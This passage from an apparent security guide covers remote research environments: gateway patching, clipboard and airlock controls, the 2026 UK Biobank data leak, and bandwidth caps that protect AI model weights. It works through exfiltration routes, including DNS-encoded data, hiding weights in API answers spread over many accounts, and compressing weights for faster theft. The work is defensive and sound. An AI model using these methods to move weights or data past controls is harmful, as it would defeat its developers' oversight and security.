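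Official deadlines come too late to serve as a patching schedule. Citrix fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-8452, on 30 June 2026. Two days later, the flaw appeared in NCSC New Zealand's alert about active attacks, *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway products* (2026). CISA added it to its own list only on 26 August and gave US federal agencies until 29 August to act, according to Help Net Security's *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)*. An agency that met this deadline could still have left its gateway unpatched for 60 days.

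Patching can also bring new problems. iTnews reported that the September fixes contained another critical flaw, although Citrix knew of no attacks that used it. Citrix issued three security bulletins in less than two weeks, so operators had to plan for repeated interruptions.

Several of the 2026 flaws affected only gateways that use SAML, a standard that lets one service confirm a user's login to another. An operator who doesn't need SAML can turn it off. Citrix updates the gateways it hosts, and the bulletins did not apply to those. A small research service may reasonably choose a hosted gateway for this reason, but it has to trust the vendor's staff and systems with every researcher's connection.

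An IP allowlist helps even when no patch exists, because most attackers cannot send anything to the flawed software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested restricting access to an organisation's own addresses as one temporary measure, according to ITPro's *Citrix NetScaler vulnerabilities being actively exploited*. The list should sit on a separate firewall in front of the gateway. If the gateway checks the addresses itself, an attacker may be able to exploit its software before the check happens.

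### Ending sessions and looking for intruders

A patch stops attackers from stealing more tokens but does not cancel the ones they already have. HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, warned after Citrix Bleed that hijacked sessions stayed active on patched gateways. It told administrators to clear the records the gateway uses to return users to the same server, and to end all login sessions and remote desktop connections, which means researchers have to log in again.

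Short sessions leave fewer live tokens to steal and make a stolen one expire sooner. But they are a poor substitute for patching, because an attacker can steal new tokens as long as the flaw remains and may need only a few minutes to install something that outlasts the session.

An attacker who has run commands on the gateway may have left a webshell, a hidden program that accepts further commands through an ordinary web address. The patch does not remove it. The NCSC advised organisations to isolate an affected system and replace it with a new, fully updated one. A specialist at the security company Qualys recommended monitoring these devices closely for at least 90 days.

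Staff should save evidence before they update or replace the gateway. The Dutch agency advised copying the gateway's memory and at least a month of logs, Help Net Security reported. Citrix supplied a program to detect break-ins but admitted that it might miss some. Beaumont pointed out that the program depended on logs that many gateways would already have overwritten. The attackers also deleted traces of their work. Staff are much more likely to find out what happened if the gateway sends its logs to a separate machine as it records them.

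To detect stolen sessions, CISA suggests checks such as looking for one user at two public IP addresses, which can also reveal a shared account. A researcher whose laptop switches from home broadband to a phone connection will trigger the same alert, so staff need a quick way to ask her. After a suspected break-in, the operator should also replace any passwords and keys that the gateway held, since the attacker may have copied them.

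### A second barrier behind the gateway

Because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the vendor knows about it, an operator should assume that the gateway will fail at some point. The data needs another barrier behind it. The secure research design from Microsoft provides one by dividing the environment into two networks:

- The first holds the virtual desktop, which serves as a "jump box", a machine that people use only to reach other machines.
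- The second holds the research machines and the data. It accepts approved kinds of connection from the first network on specific ports and refuses everything else. Its computing machines have no public internet addresses, and its main data store is not open to the internet.

The researcher logs in to the virtual desktop and from there logs in to a research machine. An attacker who takes over the gateway or the virtual desktop reaches only the first network and must still get through the second login to open the patient table.

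The barrier between the two networks gives little protection if the same login opens both. Many organisations use single sign-on, which lets a user log in to one system and then open others without proving her identity again. A stolen token might then let an attacker reach the data. The research machine should require new proof of identity, ideally in a form that an attacker who controls the gateway cannot read and reuse. A password typed through a compromised gateway may be visible to the attacker.

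Separate logins annoy researchers, and they don't stop an attacker who hijacks a session after the researcher has completed both. A separate environment for each project, as in the Data Safe Haven, limits the loss to one project. Microsoft also suggests shutting down the environment when nobody is using it, which saves money and gives an attacker fewer hours to use a stolen session.

Microsoft's article also suggests letting researchers connect through a VPN and train models on their own workstations, to save the cost of renting virtual machines. An operator who relies on screen streaming should reject this for confidential data, because a VPN can carry files as well as screen images. The researcher's workstation could then receive the records that the rest of the design keeps off it.

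## Blocking the clipboard and file transfer, and checking what leaves

Files can get around screen streaming through a VPN, and a virtual desktop set up for ordinary office work offers several other routes. These use different parts of the system, so an operator has to close each one where it operates.

| Route | How the patient table could leave | Where to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | The researcher copies it in the session and pastes it on her laptop | Virtual desktop or gateway |
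| Mapped drive | The laptop's disk appears as a folder in the session, and she saves the table there | Virtual desktop or gateway |
| Printer | She prints it at home, on paper or to a PDF file | Virtual desktop or gateway |
| USB device | A memory stick in her laptop appears in the session | Virtual desktop or gateway |
| Email | She attaches it to a message | Firewall around the environment, with no mail program inside |
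| Web access | She uploads it to a storage site | Firewall around the environment |
| Shared services | She saves it where a less restricted project can open it | Permissions on the shared folder or server |
| Export button | She downloads it as a "result" | Airlock |

Disabling the clipboard doesn't stop data from leaving by email or the web, because that traffic goes out through the virtual desktop's own network connection and never passes through the researcher's laptop. If the session has a working browser, she can upload a table to her webmail in seconds.

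Shared services are easy to overlook because they look like part of the secure environment. King's College London's *Principal Investigator Acknowledgement*, a guide to the risks of non-standard settings, warns that storage shared between projects can expose data to people without permission to see it. King's makes this storage read-only from the TRE, so researchers can open the non-sensitive files in it but cannot copy anything out to it.

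Staff can test all the controls in the table by trying to get a harmless file out through each route. They should repeat the test after every major update, since a rebuilt machine may return to its default settings.

### Whether researchers may paste text in

When the researcher copies something in the virtual desktop, the server notifies her laptop that the clipboard has changed. If she then pastes on the laptop, the laptop requests the contents and the server sends them. Many systems can also transfer files this way. Some products have a separate setting for each direction, so an operator can block copying out and still allow pasting in. SATRE permits this.

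Paste-in saves honest researchers a lot of time. A researcher can write a program on her laptop, test it on invented patient records and paste it into the session. Without paste-in, she must either retype the program, probably making mistakes, or ask the airlock staff to approve it, even if it is only ten lines long.

However, text pasted into the remote desktop can also put patients at risk. A researcher could paste in a list of names, birth dates and hospital visits and match it against the pseudonymised records. Malware on her laptop could paste in a program. One-way copying also depends on a setting that an administrator can get wrong, and researchers who find that they can copy text out may not report it.

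Barts Health's *The Secure Data Environment*, the user guide for a London hospital group's TRE, describes a stricter approach in which staff review other data, software and tools on the way in as well as on the way out. This gives staff a chance to notice a list of names before anyone can use it.

Text can still get in when the clipboard is blocked, because a program on the laptop can send it as keystrokes. At 100 characters a second, a 40,000-character script takes less than seven minutes to send. The block therefore works mainly on people who are willing to use the reviewed route. An operator can reasonably allow pasting into the session for data that would be hard to re-identify even with an outside list, and block the clipboard in both directions for anything more sensitive.

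A full block on the clipboard interferes with password managers, which often work by pasting. A researcher who needs a second password inside the session then has to type it and may choose a short one. A hardware key that works inside the session avoids this but needs its own virtual channel. Researchers also can't copy error messages into a search engine. Staff can help by keeping software manuals inside the environment and answering technical questions quickly.

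### Blocking the internet, and the exceptions

The usual firewall rule blocks every outgoing connection that an administrator has not approved. This also limits the damage a malicious package can do. The package runs with the researcher's permissions and can read the patient table, but it cannot send the data to an unapproved destination.

The rule has to cover name lookups too. Before a computer connects to a website, it gets the site's numerical address from a name server. An attacker who owns a web domain can put a few characters of data into the name being looked up, and the query may reach the attacker's server even if the firewall blocks the connection. The environment's name server should look up only approved names.

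Researchers most often need an exception to install software packages. King's gives some projects read-only access to outside sources such as GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The access is read-only because researchers could otherwise upload data or accidentally publish passwords along with their code. A simple firewall cannot enforce a read-only rule because the connection is encrypted. It can detect that the desktop has connected to GitHub, but not whether the desktop is fetching a package or uploading records to a personal account. To enforce the rule, an operator would need a proxy, an intermediate server that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

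An internal copy of the package collection is safer. Barts Health offers each project a server for R and Python packages and another for copies of shared code, so the desktop does not need to contact the public sites. An internal server that fetches packages on demand still leaves a small gap, because it passes each requested name to the public site, and a program could request invented names that spell out data. Staff can close this gap by filling the server in advance, but researchers then have to wait for any package that staff did not anticipate.

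The licence servers that some commercial programs contact create a similar problem. The firewall can restrict the connection to one address, but it usually cannot read the encrypted messages, so another program could send other data there. A thief would still have to collect the data at the other end, which is unlikely on the manufacturer's own server but more plausible if a cloud company shares the address among many customers. An operator can avoid this firewall exception by running the licence server inside the environment or buying a licence that works offline.

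Some projects briefly need the open internet, for example to set up unusual software. King's College London allows this only while the environment holds no sensitive data. A system administrator must supervise, the access must end after a fixed time, and only one machine, reserved for moving data, may connect. The ban on sensitive data provides most of the protection, because it leaves no sensitive data in the environment to leak. King's also lists MFA among its safeguards, but MFA does not limit what an approved user sends out.

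### The steps of the airlock

Once an operator has closed the other routes, the researcher's results can leave only through the airlock. A careful release works as follows:

1. The researcher saves her results in an output folder and fills in a request. She explains what each file contains, how she produced it and how many patients each figure describes.
2. The system copies the files to a holding area where she cannot change them. Otherwise she could get a harmless table approved and replace it with the patient records before its release.
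3. Software checks the size and type of each file. It also looks for malware, hidden spreadsheet columns and values that resemble patient identifiers.
4. A trained output checker reads the files and looks for figures that could reveal something about an individual.
5. A second person, who may represent the data's owner, approves or refuses the release. Some services require more approvals, as the Turing Institute does from Tier 2.
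6. The system releases exactly the files that the checkers approved, and records who requested and approved them.

Checkers have to look at totals as well as small numbers. Suppose a table shows 40 patients on one drug and 25 on another, and leaves the figure for a third drug blank because it is too small to publish. If the table gives the total as 68, any reader can subtract 40 and 25 to get the missing figure, 3. UK Biobank advises researchers to leave suppressed figures out of the total, which would make it 65 here. For rounded tables, it advises them to calculate the total from the rounded values.

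Two tables that are each acceptable alone can also reveal confidential information when compared. For example, one table might report 312 patients over 60 on a drug, and a later table might report 309 after excluding a small hospital. The difference shows that three of the patients attended that hospital. A checker can notice this only by comparing the new table with the project's earlier releases.

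Staff cannot check some files, such as trained models, by reading them. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warned that a model trained on participants' records could reproduce those records in response to a prompt. Staff would have to test such a model before releasing it or keep it inside the secure environment.

Slow checks at the airlock encourage researchers to copy figures from the screen by hand, and those figures then leave unchecked. An operator should publish its usual waiting time and hire enough checkers to meet it.

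### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank's research platform had no airlock when participants' data appeared for sale in April 2026. Its board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and the committee's report came out in June. All five members already had roles on UK Biobank committees, though an outside risk expert advised them.

In April the minister, Ian Murray, gave the first public account, which described a legitimate download by an accredited organisation. According to the report, UK Biobank now believes that people altered participants' data on the platform and then exported it against the rules.

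The investigation began on 14 April with an anonymous email, apparently from a researcher in China. It pointed to a listing on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants.

| What the seller offered | Approved project linked to the listing | The institution's explanation |
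|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | An unregistered postgraduate used a registered colleague's login and exported the data |
| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of data | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital | None that accounts for the screenshot |
| Data the listing did not describe; an extract included some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | An unregistered temporary employee used a registered researcher's account and exported the data |

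Staff posed as a buyer to get screenshots from the seller who claimed to have all 500,000 records. For the Tongji listing, a contractor obtained an extract of the data. UK Biobank could use its internal records to match the data to particular projects. In the Beijing case, it used the coded participant identifiers in the screenshot. Project-specific identifiers therefore work like a watermark, although a seller can remove them.

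The Beijing case remains unsolved. The project's leader obtained the seller's dataset and reported that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank then matched that dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the identifiers in the screenshot did belong to the Beijing project, and the committee found no clear explanation for this. UK Biobank banned both hospitals in the Beijing project but may reconsider the bans once the investigation ends.

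On 25 April, a second anonymous email accused a Chinese training company, MUMDATA, of using participants' data without permission. UK Biobank could not link the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

UK Biobank could not verify the institutions' explanations and does not know the sellers' motives. By June it had begun reviewing activity logs from the platform's supplier, which go back to mid-2024 but may be incomplete. Until that review ends, outsiders cannot tell how many other people exported records without advertising them.

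### How the records got past the download block

UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all researchers in 2021. Researchers could not take genome sequences off it, but they could still download most other data. In 2024 UK Biobank adopted a "platform by default" policy and extended the download block to all the data it supplied. By the end of August 2024 its supplier had marked the data files in thousands of existing project workspaces as non-downloadable.

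The block did not apply to files researchers had created themselves, because researchers needed to take out their results. If the 5,000-patient table had been on this platform, a researcher could have opened it, changed a column, saved it as a new file and downloaded that file, because it would have counted as her own work. The rules forbade this, but no software or staff checked what the files contained.

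Extending the mark to every file made from protected data would not have solved the problem. A chart of average blood pressure comes from the same records as a copied table, so the platform would have blocked both. A person or program has to examine the files to tell them apart.

Several other controls were in place, and none of them made up for the missing check:

| Control | What UK Biobank had | Its weakness |
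|---|---|---|
| Login | MFA, introduced after earlier security alerts | A registered researcher can help someone else log in |
| Monitoring of the platform | The supplier reported suspicious activity, including unusual downloads | The reports came after the event |
| Searches for leaked data | A contractor monitored the internet and the dark web | The searches did not find the listings |
| Rules | Training, a contract and annual compliance reports | They relied on researchers and institutions to be honest |

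The committee's report does not say when MFA began or whether every user had to use it. The outside risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

An airlock prevents new copies from leaving the platform but does not affect the copies of UK Biobank data that were already outside it. Before the 2024 change, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies, and about 200 had exemptions that let them keep data outside the platform. Researchers have also published records by accident, often by posting analysis code online with data attached. UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026).

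### Closing and reopening the platform

According to Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), the government asked UK Biobank to suspend access until it had a technical way to prevent such downloads. UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and stopped all running analyses. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May.

That date soon proved unrealistic. Researchers complained of lost work and missed thesis deadlines. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw from the study or limit their involvement. UK Biobank did not charge researchers for data storage during the closure, and it later extended every project by six months.

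Digital Health reported that UK Biobank at first planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily. A size limit makes it harder to take a large dataset at once, but a table of 5,000 patients can be smaller than a single high-resolution chart. A thief could also split a larger table into small files and export them over time. By June the board had accepted that the platform must stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs.

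The committee's report describes a manual check at first and an automated one later. In the automated system, an "airlock framework" will hold the files and a "decision engine" will use AI to check whether they contain participants' records, so that staff need to review fewer files. According to the report, the framework is expected by November 2026. The report gives two dates for the complete system, early 2027 in one place and the second quarter of 2027 in another. In April, UK Biobank had expected automated checks around the end of 2026.

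UK Biobank calls the automated system the first of its kind, so staff can't judge it by results elsewhere. Before relying on it, they could test whether it catches disguised records, such as a patient table with renamed columns or values hidden in an image. They should also keep reviewing a random sample of the files it approves.

In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, announced a phased reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first, and manual checks with limited capacity would begin later in the year. This order is sensible because researchers can resume their analyses before the checkers are ready, although they cannot publish until their results are released.

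UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set further conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts had to confirm that it was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied. UK Biobank was also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources. Institutions had to complete their training, annual reports and data deletion before their researchers could return.

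The platform was still closed in mid-September, when researchers were asking on UK Biobank's forum whether they could at least continue their analyses. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* later reported that independent experts had judged the platform secure, but that government data controllers had yet to give final approval. The new rules include mandatory two-factor login and a 15-minute inactivity limit. Some researchers were still barred because they had not removed participants' data from private code repositories.

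On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases and that UK Biobank would vet researchers and institutions more strictly and look more actively for violations. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they will be able to take off the platform.

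### Whether the platform was a TRE

medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, had questioned the platform a month before the listings came to light. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) argued that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking". It added that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform satisfied the Five Safes.

The June report confirms that medConfidential was right about the missing check. UK Biobank claimed to follow the Five Safes, but for "safe outputs" it relied on reviewing researchers' publications. Such a review can catch a table that reveals too much about a patient, but not a file that someone exports and never publishes.

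UK Biobank's main defence is its scale. It estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, and it had already begun work on an automated system. Eighty checkers would be about one for every 360 of the 28,582 researchers on its mailing list. The committee also noted that the software for secure environments did not exist when UK Biobank first released data in 2012.

The check was expensive at this scale, but UK Biobank had other options. It could have limited how many files each project exported, or admitted fewer projects until it had enough checkers. It now plans to start with a limited amount of manual checking, which suggests that it could have run a smaller service earlier. It had also agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks were in place. The other health data stayed available without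 those checks.

The platform did not meet the definition of a TRE as a place where researchers analyse data without receiving a copy. It stopped them from downloading the original files but let them copy those files and download the copies. Blocking the clipboard would have made little difference, because researchers could still have exported data without anyone checking it.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, called the move to the platform and the end of participant-level downloads the most important change. UK Biobank had moved to the platform almost two years before the listings appeared, so the move alone was not enough. The Department of Health and Social Care has since published guidance on access to genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which focuses on the Five Safes, according to BioNews.

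A reviewer can use a table of invented patients to test any service for the same weakness. She loads the table as protected data, logs in as an ordinary researcher, changes one column, saves the table under a new name and asks to export it. If the file arrives on her laptop before anyone has looked at it, the service has no working airlock.

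## Calculating how much can leave through a permitted connection

An airlock checks the files that a researcher asks to export, but not the picture sent to her screen. The operator cannot close the connection that carries this picture without ending her session. But the operator can calculate the most data that could leave through the connection, even without knowing how a thief would try to use it.

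### Why the speed of a connection limits every leak

One bit can distinguish two possibilities, two bits can distinguish four, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ. If a secret file could equally well be any of 2ⁿ files, a thief cannot reliably identify it from fewer than n bits. A connection that delivers R bits a second for t seconds therefore reveals at most

R × t bits

of information about the file. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, apply this to a data centre. If only 10 GB leaves the building, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

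A bandwidth cap is an enforced limit on how much data can cross a boundary in a given time. It limits every route through the connection, including undiscovered ones, whereas blocking the clipboard closes only one known route.

The cap has to count everything the connection carries. Each message has a header with details such as its destination, and a thief could hide data there. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, notes that securing this overhead is harder than simply counting the bits on the wire. The timing of messages can also carry information. A line that physically cannot run faster than the cap avoids most of these problems. The cap does not limit data that leaves through a second cable or on a disk that someone carries out of the building.

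### How long different files would take

The following table shows the shortest time in which four files could leave through a remote desktop. It rests on these assumptions:

- A screen of text holds 5,000 characters, each worth one byte (eight bits), and a program on the researcher's side reads one screen a second.
- A picture stream runs at 5 Mbit/s without pause, the rate Microsoft recommends planning for, and every bit of it carries stolen data.
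- The patient table covers 1,000 people, with 20 fields of about five characters each.
- The adapter is a small file of changes that turns a public model into a private one.
- Both models take up one byte per parameter, which is one of the numbers that make up the weights. The smaller has 100 billion parameters and the larger has 1.05 trillion.

| File | Size | As screens of text | One picture stream | Ten picture streams |
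|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient table | 100 KB | 20 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 5.6 hours | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Smaller model | 100 GB | 231 days | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Larger model | 1.05 TB | 6.7 years | 19 days | 1.9 days |

A real theft would take longer, because streaming software discards some detail from the picture and the thief would have to correct the resulting errors. A screen can carry any kind of file, not only readable text, so blocking file transfer does not change these limits.

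The patient table fills only 20 screens. An operator would have to limit the connection to about one bit every 40 seconds for the table to take a year to steal, and no session could run at that speed. A bandwidth cap therefore can't protect microdata of this size, and the service has to rely on its other controls.

The larger model would take 19 days to stream continuously, or 58 days if the researcher worked eight hours a day, and a session that runs at full speed throughout should attract attention. But ten people working together, or one person with ten accounts, could finish in about two days by streaming continuously.

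Adapters are small because they don't store a separate change for every weight. LoRA, the common type that Rinberg and colleagues used, calculates the changes to a d × k grid of weights by multiplying two thin grids, one d × r and the other r × k. The adapter stores only those two grids, which contain r × (d + k) numbers. If d and k are both 8,000 and r is 16, it stores 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million, or 250 times fewer.

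*Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a blog post about the same research, roughly estimates how long it would take to steal a private adapter from an organisation that runs it with a public model. A team of about 20 people might receive 0.7 GB a day from the model in normal use. An adapter of 10 to 200 MB could leave within that traffic in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

### Working backwards to a cap

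An operator can turn the calculation round and ask how slow the connection must be for a theft to take a chosen time:

cap = file size in bits ÷ time in seconds.

The larger model is 8.4 trillion bits, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. To make copying the model out take more than a year, total outbound data must stay below about 266,000 bits a second, or 2.9 GB a day.

By Microsoft's typical figures, 266 kbit/s is just enough for one person to edit a document or a simple spreadsheet, but too little for web pages with many images. Everyone who uses the connection shares this cap, so five researchers would get 53 kbit/s each, less than Microsoft's figure for word processing alone.

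The operator could allow short bursts and limit the total instead. If bursts may add B bits to a steady rate of R bits per second, at most B + R × t bits can leave in t seconds. Bursts make scrolling smoother but barely change the daily allowance. One researcher streaming at 5 Mbit/s would use up 2.9 GB in 77 minutes.

Capping the connection between the desktop and the researcher tightly enough to protect the weights would therefore make the desktop too slow for a team to use. The operator should instead cap the connection between the weights and the desktop.

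### Where the cap goes

The machines with direct access to the weights are in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network, and the virtual desktop is outside it. The researcher's code runs on the model inside the enclave and sends its results to the desktop over a slow, capped link. Because the desktop never receives the weights, it cannot display them, so its screen image can travel to her laptop at full speed.

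Capping the link that all desktop sessions share also limits researchers who collude, because ten of them together can take no more data than one could alone in the same time. If each session had its own cap of 266 kbit/s instead, ten sessions could take the larger model in about five weeks.

This limit means researchers cannot bring large intermediate results to their desktops. Suppose an interpretability researcher records 10,000 numbers in each of a model's 100 layers for every token (a word or word fragment) it reads, and each number takes two bytes. That is 2 MB per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 2 GB, most of a day's allowance for the whole team. She would have to analyse the numbers inside the enclave and send out only a chart or a table. Nearly 29,000 charts of 100 KB each would fit into the same allowance.

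An operator should base the cap on how much researchers need to take out, even if the one-year calculation would allow more. A thief could use any spare capacity to take data out without slowing anyone else down.

### From public services to the SL5 standard

Developers first considered caps for a harder case, a commercial service that sends text to millions of customers. Greenblatt argued in 2024 that weights are much larger than most things a defender wants to protect, such as emails or source code. He estimated a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force attackers to get past the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that limiting uploads and compressing the model's answers would be a useful defence. He stressed that he was not a security expert.

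A cap on outgoing data must leave room for customers' answers. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is roughly 1 TB. A cap just high enough for the answers would therefore also let the weights out in a day. A reader rightly objected that people would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A thief would therefore probably take a small share of the traffic over a longer period.

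Compressing the model's answers allows a lower cap on outgoing data, because text usually compresses more than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues compressed samples of chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size without losing any information. They also tried a more extreme method: a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, and a large model inside sends back only a "yes" or "no" to each of ten questions about the draft.

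The method corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's wrong answers in the easier tests and 7% to 38% in the harder ones, counting only problems that the large model had got right. In the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The large model could see the correct solution when it replied, so the method may do worse in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a cap in real use, the "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that the company introduced in 2025. These limit the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights and can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic gives no figures for the limits, but it wants to lower them until a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before staff noticed. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems,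 which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

The most detailed public requirements are in a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from SL1, which resists amateurs, to SL5, which resists the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, adapt an existing NIST catalogue of security controls to that top level. Two of the controls concern the cap:

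- SC-7(10) requires a physical limit on the data that flows out of a weight enclave. Hardware must enforce it, so that it still holds if a thief has defeated the other defences and nobody has noticed.
- SC-7(21) requires the developer to isolate every system that needs direct access to the weights inside an enclave. This covers training, fine-tuning and interpretability work as well as ordinary use of the model. Anything that does not need the weights stays outside.

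SC-7(21) keeps the heaviest traffic inside the enclave, so the link that SC-7(10) limits can be slow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outgoing data further by combining results, extracting only the necessary information and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks or other physical media. Two enclaves may not have a direct network connection, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

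The draft gives no bandwidth figure. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to base the limit on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and they list the exact thresholds as an open question. They also state that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A developer whose model is small, or whose researchers need very large outputs, needs other controls.

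An outside research team meets this assumption more easily than a public service does, because a few dozen people who export charts and short tables need a tiny fraction of the bandwidth that millions of customers use. The developer can therefore set a much lower cap for a research enclave than for the machines that serve customers, as long as the two do not share a link.

### Smaller files and more accounts

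The one-year calculation uses the size of the stored file, but a thief may be able to shrink it first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss if he then paid for further training to repair the damage.

Their tests support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters about 14-fold, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model of 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at about 7-fold compression and to 48.5% at about 11-fold, although that model received much less repair training. The 100-fold figure rests partly on measurements of how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals,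 without tests of whether those models still worked.

A cautious operator should still allow for this much compression. The larger model in the table already uses 8 bits per parameter, so compression that makes a 16-bit model 16 times smaller would make this model's file only eight times smaller.

| Version of the larger model | Size | Time through one 5 Mbit/s stream | Cap that makes theft take a year |
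|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | 1,050 GB | 19 days | 266 kbit/s |
| 1 bit per parameter (16-fold claim) | 131 GB | 2.4 days | 33 kbit/s |
| 0.16 bits per parameter (100-fold claim) | 21 GB | 9 hours | 5 kbit/s |

Even the lowest of these caps would let out 58 MB a day, enough for hundreds of charts. No desktop stream could work at that speed, which is another reason to put the cap between the weights and the desktop.

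Brown and colleagues also calculate how long a theft from a public service would take when the thief hides data in the answers to many accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. Doubling the number of accounts halves the time.

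In the paper's example, a thief uses 200,000 accounts to steal a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. By the formula, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If staff have a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the chance that the thief finishes undetected is (1 − 0.001)ᵀ, where T is the number of days. Compression raises that chance from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the thief could extract the compressed model in less than four days.

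These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier thief would probably be easier to detect. The formula also shows that a shared cap limits the thief however many accounts he opens, because the total traffic to his accounts, E × N, cannot exceed the capacity of the link.

A thief may not need the whole file either. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which seems reasonable if the thief wants to run it. But an incomplete copy could reveal how the developer designed the model. To prevent that, an operator should set the cap low enough to stop even a small fraction of the file from leaving before staff detect the theft. If they would detect it within a week, for example, a cap of 266 kbit/s lets out up to 20 GB, or about 2% of the uncompressed file.

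A cap also protects less if models get smaller. In a later note on his post, Greenblatt found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had begun to build smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that one of them had about 100 billion parameters. For the theft of a model that size to take a year at one byte per parameter, the cap would have to be 25 kbit/s, or lower if the thief could compress the weights. For the 100 MB adapter, it would be 25 bits, or about three characters, a second. An operator who hosts a public model with a private adapter therefore can't rely on a cap to protect the adapter.

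A cap on outgoing data also does not stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt points out that someone who has broken in could run the model without the usual monitoring. He considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious problem.

### Secrets that fit on one screen

AI developers also have secrets that are much smaller than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Such an insight may be a few lines of code or a single setting, and it can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone happens to see.

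Algorithmic secrets resemble the patient table more than they resemble the weights, because a short text can reveal them. A full screen of text is 40,000 bits, which would cross a link capped at 33 kbit/s in just over a second, and a researcher who has read it can remember the main point without copying anything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned several years of these improvements could train a similar model at a fraction of the cost.

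Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people can see all of it. For a remote session, the developer should keep training code, internal documents and design notes off the researcher's desktop unless her project needs them. The developer should also check error messages and configuration files, which may reveal how the model was built.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate the protection of insights separately from that of weights, and a developer may reasonably choose different levels for the two. A strict bandwidth cap contributes to the rating for weights but does very little to protect insights. However, anyone who obtains the weights may also be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

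## Setting up a remote session with model weights

Most outside testers of AI models work without access to the weights. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets programs send queries to a model (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning through the API, so METR did not have to handle the weights.

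Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, argue that this is too little for a good audit. They call testing by query ad hoc and shallow, and say it is unreliable for finding the inputs that make a model misbehave. They consider interpretability work almost impossible without gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would change its answer. An API that returns only text does not provide gradients.

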